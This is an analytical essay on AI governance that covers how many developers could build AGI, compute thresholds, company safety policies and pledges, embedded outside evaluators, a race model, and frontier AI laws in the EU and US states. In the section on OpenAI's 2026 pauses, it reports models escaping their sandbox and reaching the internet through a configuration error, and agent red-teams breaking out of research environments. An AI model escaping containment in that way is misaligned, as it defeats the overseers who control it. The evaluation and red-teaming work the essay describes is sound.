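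The forecasts may also prove too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but argues that the race to scale it up isn't over. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of its figure for xAI's Grok-3 from six months earlier. But if fewer models than expected pass 10²⁶ FLOP, that won't necessarily mean fewer developers are approaching AGI.

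### New companies and national programmes

The most conspicuous newcomers are companies that start with a lot of money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2022 law that regulated the leading developers by name would not have covered xAI.

Founders often come from leading laboratories. Former OpenAI staff helped to found Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, while Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. Founders bring their expertise, so a new company can start well ahead of where its founders' former employer started. The former employer's safety policy does not bind them at the new company. Companies can also drop out quickly. Inflection trained two of the models on Epoch's list, but Microsoft hired its leaders and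 most of its staff in 2024.

National programmes have played a smaller part, as far as is publicly known. Only two of the projects in the 2020 survey were entirely within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Governments more often funded work elsewhere, as the European Commission did with the Human Brain Project. States can also develop AI through companies they own. Epoch estimates that Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its Metabrain model, just above the European threshold. A wealthy state that decided to build AGI could presumably buy chips and hire researchers as xAI did, if other countries would sell it the chips.

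### Open-weight developers and the people who modify their models

Several Chinese companies have come close to the frontier with much less compute and published their models' weights. GPT-4, released in 2023 and trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth of that compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two points below GPT-5. Both Chinese models used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so counts of models above that threshold now miss some of the strongest developers.

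Better algorithms explain part of this. Another possible explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation is the main explanation, these companies are good at following the leaders but would probably slow down if the leaders did. Rules for the leaders would then be more effective than you would expect from the number of developers alone.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. This is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag was around three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

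The lag seems to be somewhat longer in computer security. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released the month before by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It performed about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version.

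All these figures compare only models that outsiders can test. A company may use its best system internally for months before releasing it, in which case open-weight developers lag by more than the measured gap. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. Still, if the four-month lag held when a closed laboratory built AGI, somebody could publish the weights of a comparable system before most legislatures had held a hearing.

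Publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of potential developers, because anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. Further training can add important abilities. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and Epoch counts the two as one because only V3 needed a new large training run. Another company with V3's weights could have tried the same. Nobody knows how many groups are doing such work. Hardware is not a major obstacle to running the models, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

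### Rising costs at the frontier

Rising costs, however, make it harder for new projects to appear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, so its annual rate of spending has grown about ninetyfold. Few organisations can keep up. Even Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

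In its 2025 forecast, Epoch assumed that if recent trends continued, the hardware for the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2030, and 11 notable models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run. The number of such models falls to three in its conservative scenario, where only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, and rises to 56 in its aggressive scenario. These figures are starting assumptions based on a weak historical trend, so they mainly show how uncertain the future number of leading developers is.

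Rising costs and the spread of open-weight models can coexist, because building the most capable model is getting more expensive while matching last year's best is getting cheaper. There may be about ten leading developers for years while the number just behind them keeps growing. If only the most capable systems at any given time are dangerous, regulators can concentrate on the leading developers, but if systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, regulators will have more projects to cover every year after the first one reaches that level.

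### Hard cases

The surveys mostly tested whether a group aimed to build AGI, while compute thresholds roughly test whether it can. Neither test is enough alone. Besides the 72, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 groups that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some may have used the term to attract attention. Amazon and Alibaba had enormous resources in 2020 but no visible AGI project, so only a test of ability could have identified them.

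It isn't always clear what counts as one project. The 2020 survey counted OpenCog and SingularityNET separately, although Ben Goertzel led both and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. For estimating risk, it is better to count two teams as two projects if they build separate systems and make separate decisions, even if one company owns both.

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it a little further for a particular use, is usually not an AGI project. A firm that only wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, for example, isn't trying to build AGI and couldn't if it tried. But better open-weight models from other developers could give it that ability. If the best open-weight model were one modest round of training short of AGI, every firm that could afford that round would be able to build AGI. And if somebody published the weights of an AGI, users wouldn't need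 to build anything, so a rule for projects would have to extend to people who run or alter models.

Volunteers might also lend their computers to train a model together over the internet. Such a network counts as one project if somebody coordinates it, because no volunteer could build AGI alone. Finding a person or organisation to hold responsible would be harder, though. Seven of the 72 projects in 2020 had no formal institution behind them. If a network's organisers gave up, or a court ordered them to stop, others with a copy of the code and the latest weights could continue elsewhere. The size of the model such a network could train depends on progress in decentralised training.

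A secret state programme would clearly count as an AGI project, but it would be hard to detect. Fitzgerald and colleagues found nine projects with military connections, mostly through funding for basic research, and no evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They acknowledged that a government with such a programme would probably keep it classified. If regulators covered all twelve developers on Epoch's list but missed one secret programme, they would believe they had covered every project when they had covered 92 per cent, and the missing project might be one of the best funded.

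Finally, a laboratory might never release a product. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. That aim made it an AGI project from the start, but it could train a very large model without appearing in the counts, because Epoch includes only publicly known models and Kumar and Manning forecast only released ones. A safety rule that took effect when a developer put a model on sale would not apply to such a laboratory until it had already built the system the rule was meant to make safe.

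## What safety measures at a single laboratory can and cannot do

Most safety measures at frontier developers began as the developers' own choices. A company may write a policy for its own models, sign a joint pledge, let in outside evaluators, give way to pressure from its staff or investors, or pause training. These measures cover anywhere from one project to a dozen or more, and nearly all of them last only as long as the company wants them to.

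### Companies' own safety policies

Under a typical safety policy, a company regularly tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a set threshold. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight developers had published. Three of the eight, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had committed to pausing development or deployment if they could not adequately manage the risks. Meta and xAI also had policies with thresholds, but the institute's summaries mention only stronger safeguards, not a pause. Among the Chinese developers, the institute found no public policy on existential risk at DeepSeek or Alibaba, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, told it that a strategy was still in preparation.

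A company can withdraw such a promise as easily as it made it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, a change the company could make without anyone's permission. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

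### Joint pledges

A pledge signed by several companies covers more projects than one laboratory's own measures, but signatories don't always keep it. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

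A broader pledge followed on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which secured the pledge with South Korea, the companies promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories included Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge reached beyond America and its allies. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also listed organisations that had joined after the summit. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among the original sixteen.

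The signatories have kept these promises unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all signed at Seoul and had published threshold policies by November 2025. Zhipu had no explicit strategy for existential risk a year and a half after signing. Whether Anthropic's revised policy meets the Seoul promise depends on what counts as "sufficiently" mitigated, which the signatories largely judge for themselves.

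The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
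2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The Accord isn't legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text provides for no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply while testing for different things. Press reports relayed by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, credit Meta's chief executive with writing the Accord, which would mean that one of the companies it covers drafted the rules.

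The Accord's six signatories are half of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other six are ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Aramco, Mistral and Inflection. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which came close to the frontier with less compute, did not sign either.

The companies took more than two months to agree on dates. After meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they promised to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. A company that misses these dates won't be breaking the law.

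### Outside evaluators

Before the Accord, two of its signatories had made a more demanding promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data or details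 of a model's architecture, and METR may then tell the public whether it considers the removal justified. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. OpenAI will give them the access it thinks each assessment requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include unfinished models, source code and training data. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

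Many researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

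Good evaluators find problems that a company has missed. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. However, evaluators can work only where a company admits them, and they can't order it to stop. Their access may also be brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement. It is also unclear who should pay for this work, as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian observes in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it assesses has a reason to soften its criticism.

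### Pressure from staff and investors

Employees know more than outsiders about what their company is doing, and frontier developers compete hard to hire them. Amodei made his September pledge after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology's dangers. Their departures may have contributed to the pledge, though the timing doesn't prove it.

A company can also resist outside scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals weakened outside evaluation, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look.

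Staff pressure affects one company at a time, and it fades as the people who applied it leave. Investors could in principle influence more companies, since one fund may own shares in several developers. But they also profit from rapid growth, which makes them unreliable allies for anyone who wants to slow development.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped part of its work in 2026. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the pause was partial. The company halted reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early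 September.

The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI halted both training and internal use of its most capable models. The halt lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access.

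Competitors kept releasing models. On 21 August DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model, according to Bloomberg. During the September pause Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as Reuters and 9to5Google reported. But Anthropic had also announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

All three models would probably have appeared without the pauses, because developers usually finish most of a model's training well before they release it. The dates therefore don't show that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. Neither pause tested whether a company will accept losing its lead, since eleven days is only about a tenth of the four months by which the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. The pauses do show that a frontier developer can stop at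 short notice, without a law that requires it, and can use the time to find serious faults. They provide much less evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

### Why one company's restraint buys little time

If the leading laboratory stops, the next dangerous capability arrives when the second laboratory develops it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year. The capability then arrives three months later, and the last nine months of the pause add no further delay. The delay would be longer if the followers had been learning from the leader's models, because they would slow down too. The delay might also be less useful than it looks, since the laboratory that takes the lead may be less careful.

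A company that foresees this has a reason to make its promises depend on what rivals do, as Anthropic's revised policy does. The policy is defensible for a single company, since stopping alone could leave the frontier to developers with weaker safeguards. But if every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, none will pause in a close race, when all of them are most tempted to cut corners.

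New companies add to the difficulty because they have promised nothing, and a joint pledge covers them only if they choose to join it. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab both appeared after the Seoul summit, and neither has signed the Accord.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the pressure to cut corners into a simple mathematical model. It works as follows:

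1. There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race.
4. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

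When µ is high, skill matters a great deal and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s in either case and the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

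se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e).

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the best team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions.

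The table applies these formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

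In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. This could count against publishing detailed reports on what each laboratory's models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and their model leaves out agreements.

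The model can also be used to estimate what one careful laboratory achieves, a case that Armstrong and colleagues don't work out. With five teams, µ = 2, full enmity and no information about capabilities, each team has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team always chooses complete safety and the others know it will, its chance of winning drops to about 4 per cent. The other four choose a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.40, because they face less competition, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50 per cent. It would fall by almost exactly the same amount if the careful team left the race.

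All these percentages depend on strong simplifications. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the danger from projects that finish later is left out. There is a single race with a fixed number of teams, all with the same enmity towards one another, and precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on LessWrong, one reader objects that developers need some safety work just to make a system effective in the real world. That is surely true of ordinary reliability, and it would make the race less dangerous than the formulas imply, but it is less clearly true of precautions against rare disasters, which customers never see. The same reader suggests adding a government regulator to the model.

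### How one laboratory's practice spreads

The best reason to value a laboratory's safety measures is that they often have effects beyond that laboratory. Other companies can copy a published method, a common practice can become law, and a leading laboratory that holds back may make an agreement possible. There are documented cases of the first two, and a partial case of the third.

Threshold policies have spread widely among Western developers. Anthropic published its first in 2023, and by late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had found comparable policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Copying probably explains only part of this, since all five companies had also promised at Seoul to be open about their approach to safety. The practice had spread much less in China, and some companies adopted a weaker version, with thresholds but no clear promise to pause.

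Commitments to outside evaluation weakened in a similar way, but much faster. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman publicly pledged the same. The Accord, signed 17 days after Altman's pledge, extended the idea to four more companies but required only an "independent external auditor or evaluator", without specifying a level of access. OpenAI then cited the Accord when it announced its narrower programme. Within about two months, the idea had spread from one company to six, but only Anthropic had clearly put the original version into practice.

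Technical fixes may spread to other projects more easily than promises do. When OpenAI's agents found flaws in open-source software during the September pause, the company reported them to the software's maintainers. Every project that uses the software can now install the repaired version, including projects that never signed a pledge. Developers have a selfish reason to install it, since they don't want intruders in their own systems. Only measures that benefit whoever adopts them spread this way. A laboratory gains much less from copying a rival's decision to train more slowly.

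Experts seem more comfortable with measures inside a laboratory than with ones that link laboratories. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists what AGI laboratories should do and received 51 replies. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models and test for dangerous capabilities. The average practice scored 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, but notifying other laboratories scored 0.4, the lowest of all, and letting laboratories scrutinise one another scored 0.7. Sharing information about security also links laboratories, but nobody opposed it. The survey took place in spring 2023 and its sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about opinion today.

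Schuett and colleagues also sketch how a practice becomes law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into rules, though these steps often overlap. Something like this has happened with threshold policies, which influenced the European Union's Code of Practice and some American state laws. A law can apply to companies that would never have volunteered, and no single company can undo it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord leaves open the possibility that its four layers will become law.

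Voluntary measures can also take the place of laws, because a government can more easily justify not passing a law when companies have signed a promise. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the other direction, towards self-policing by companies, while calls for regulation were growing.

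The hope that a leader's restraint will lead to a wider agreement has the least evidence behind it. Amodei's proposal probably helped to produce the Accord, which was an achievement because its six signatories are fierce competitors. But all six are American companies, and they agreed to check their work, not to slow it. Zuckerberg reportedly first pitched the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, yet no Chinese developer signed it. On the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that there would be a winner and a loser in superintelligence and "probably not" a second place. A government that believes this will not easily accept a pause, even if its leading company offers one.

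A leading developer that has paused can offer to stay paused if others join it, but it has little time to negotiate because it loses its bargaining power once a rival catches up. Current estimates put the gap between developers at a few months, while arms-control treaties have often taken years to negotiate.

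## Laws that cover a class of developers instead of a list

A law can cover developers that don't exist yet if it describes a class of developers instead of listing names. For example, a law for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered xAI once it began training Grok-3, even if the law had passed before xAI existed. Unlike a pledge, such a law applies to new developers without their consent.

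It is hard to define a class that includes the dangerous projects and few others. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute and revenue. They can also use spending, test results, a company's type of business, or an official's decision about a particular company or model.

### What a scope test can measure

Compute is the usual starting point for defining the class. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small developers, because they can't afford such large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that governments could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to build it. But these advantages depend on pretraining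 remaining the main source of new capabilities.

Training compute thresholds began to look doubtful in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which became more capable through reinforcement learning and through "thinking" for longer before it answered. The compute a model uses while answering, called inference compute, does not count towards a training threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that same month, had a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each used less training compute.

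Developers can also exploit uncertainty about what to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its final training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data, and 1 × 10²⁵ on a failed stretch that it has to repeat. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if everything counts and 8 × 10²⁵ if only the final run does, so whether the company is above a threshold of 10²⁶ depends on the accounting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases, such as whether a new model should count if it was trained below the threshold using a much more efficient design that a regulated model discovered.

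Revenue is easier to check, and a revenue test spares companies that may struggle to pay for compliance. But it misses a company that has raised billions and sells nothing. It also applies late if the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, since a start-up that earned its first $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A spending test covers such a start-up sooner, but misses developers that achieve good results cheaply. Under either test, a company might split itself into several smaller ones to avoid being covered, so laws usually combine the figures for all companies under common control.

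A criterion based on measured capability is closest to what regulators care about, and it could cover a model that was cheap to train or a modified copy of somebody else's. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and keep it up to date. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer could avoid regulation by not looking for these abilities or by testing badly. The model might also perform below its real ability.

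A law can instead cover everyone in a certain line of business, as banking law does for firms that take deposits. Regulators don't have to measure anything technical, and the law covers new companies when they open for business. But it wouldn't cover a laboratory with no customers, a volunteer network, or an army. A company could also avoid the law by delaying its launch or by offering its model only in ways that fall outside the definition.

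Under designation, an official decides whether a particular developer or model belongs to the class, so nobody is covered automatically. Designation can deal with cases that no formula anticipated, but it depends on the official having good information, acting in time, and being able to defend the decision in court. In 2016, the American insurer MetLife persuaded a federal judge to overturn the government's designation of it as important to the stability of the financial system. An AI developer with a few months' lead could do a lot during a similar lawsuit.

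### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should focus on the large companies that develop frontier AI, and much less on particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Their main argument for such a test is that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, so legislators would not have to revise it as often.

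They also argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, fail to screen out an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Rules about the properties of models would address none of this. Such rules would also work poorly when a company's two models are dangerous only if used together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

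Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. This is a persistent problem in rules for models because developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and attach new software. Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities found in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whatever it called the resulting system.

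Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this by comparing how regulators treat drugs and banks. A pharmaceutical company usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. They argue that a widely used AI system also needs continuous supervision, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and a flaw in one part of a company can compromise the rest.

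One objection is that companies would hide their spending in subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for the big American laboratories, but less so for foreign companies whose accounts American officials can't inspect.

A more serious objection is that developers below the spending line could become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this may happen if, for example, the ability to make biological weapons spreads to models well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict limits on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they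 favour heavy investment in making society more resilient.

The line may also be harder to set than the sample suggests. Anthropic was already a frontier developer in 2023, but it may have spent less than $1 billion on research that year, even with salaries added to its $433 million bill for compute and infrastructure. A line low enough to include it would now also include many companies that are far from the frontier.

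Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that combines the two approaches. Training one large model brings a developer under the rules, which then apply to how the whole company behaves. They call this a sensible intermediate step. Most recent American laws and bills are closer to this combination than to a pure spending test.

### The European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. All providers must meet documentation and copyright requirements, though the Act exempts those that release models under free and open-source licences from most of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

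A model belongs to this second group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model that used less compute in this group, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers, among other things, the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it.

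Companies that modify a model can become its legal provider. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For example, a firm that retrains a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as the provider of the modified model. A typical fine-tuning job would use far too little compute to qualify.

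The Act has two exclusions that matter a great deal for AGI. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that plans to sell its model still has to notify the Commission in advance, but one that trains an AGI purely for its own research could remain outside the Act.

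The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act and must show compliance another way.

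### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. The law's text, as recorded in the AGORA database's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

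Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when deploying it, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

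SB 53 applies once training begins, so it covers some work inside laboratories that the European law exempts as research. But its drafters gave up some coverage to get it passed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, but the legislature can ignore them.

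New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it as applying to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the same two thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and a start date of 1 January 2028 for large developers' safety plans.

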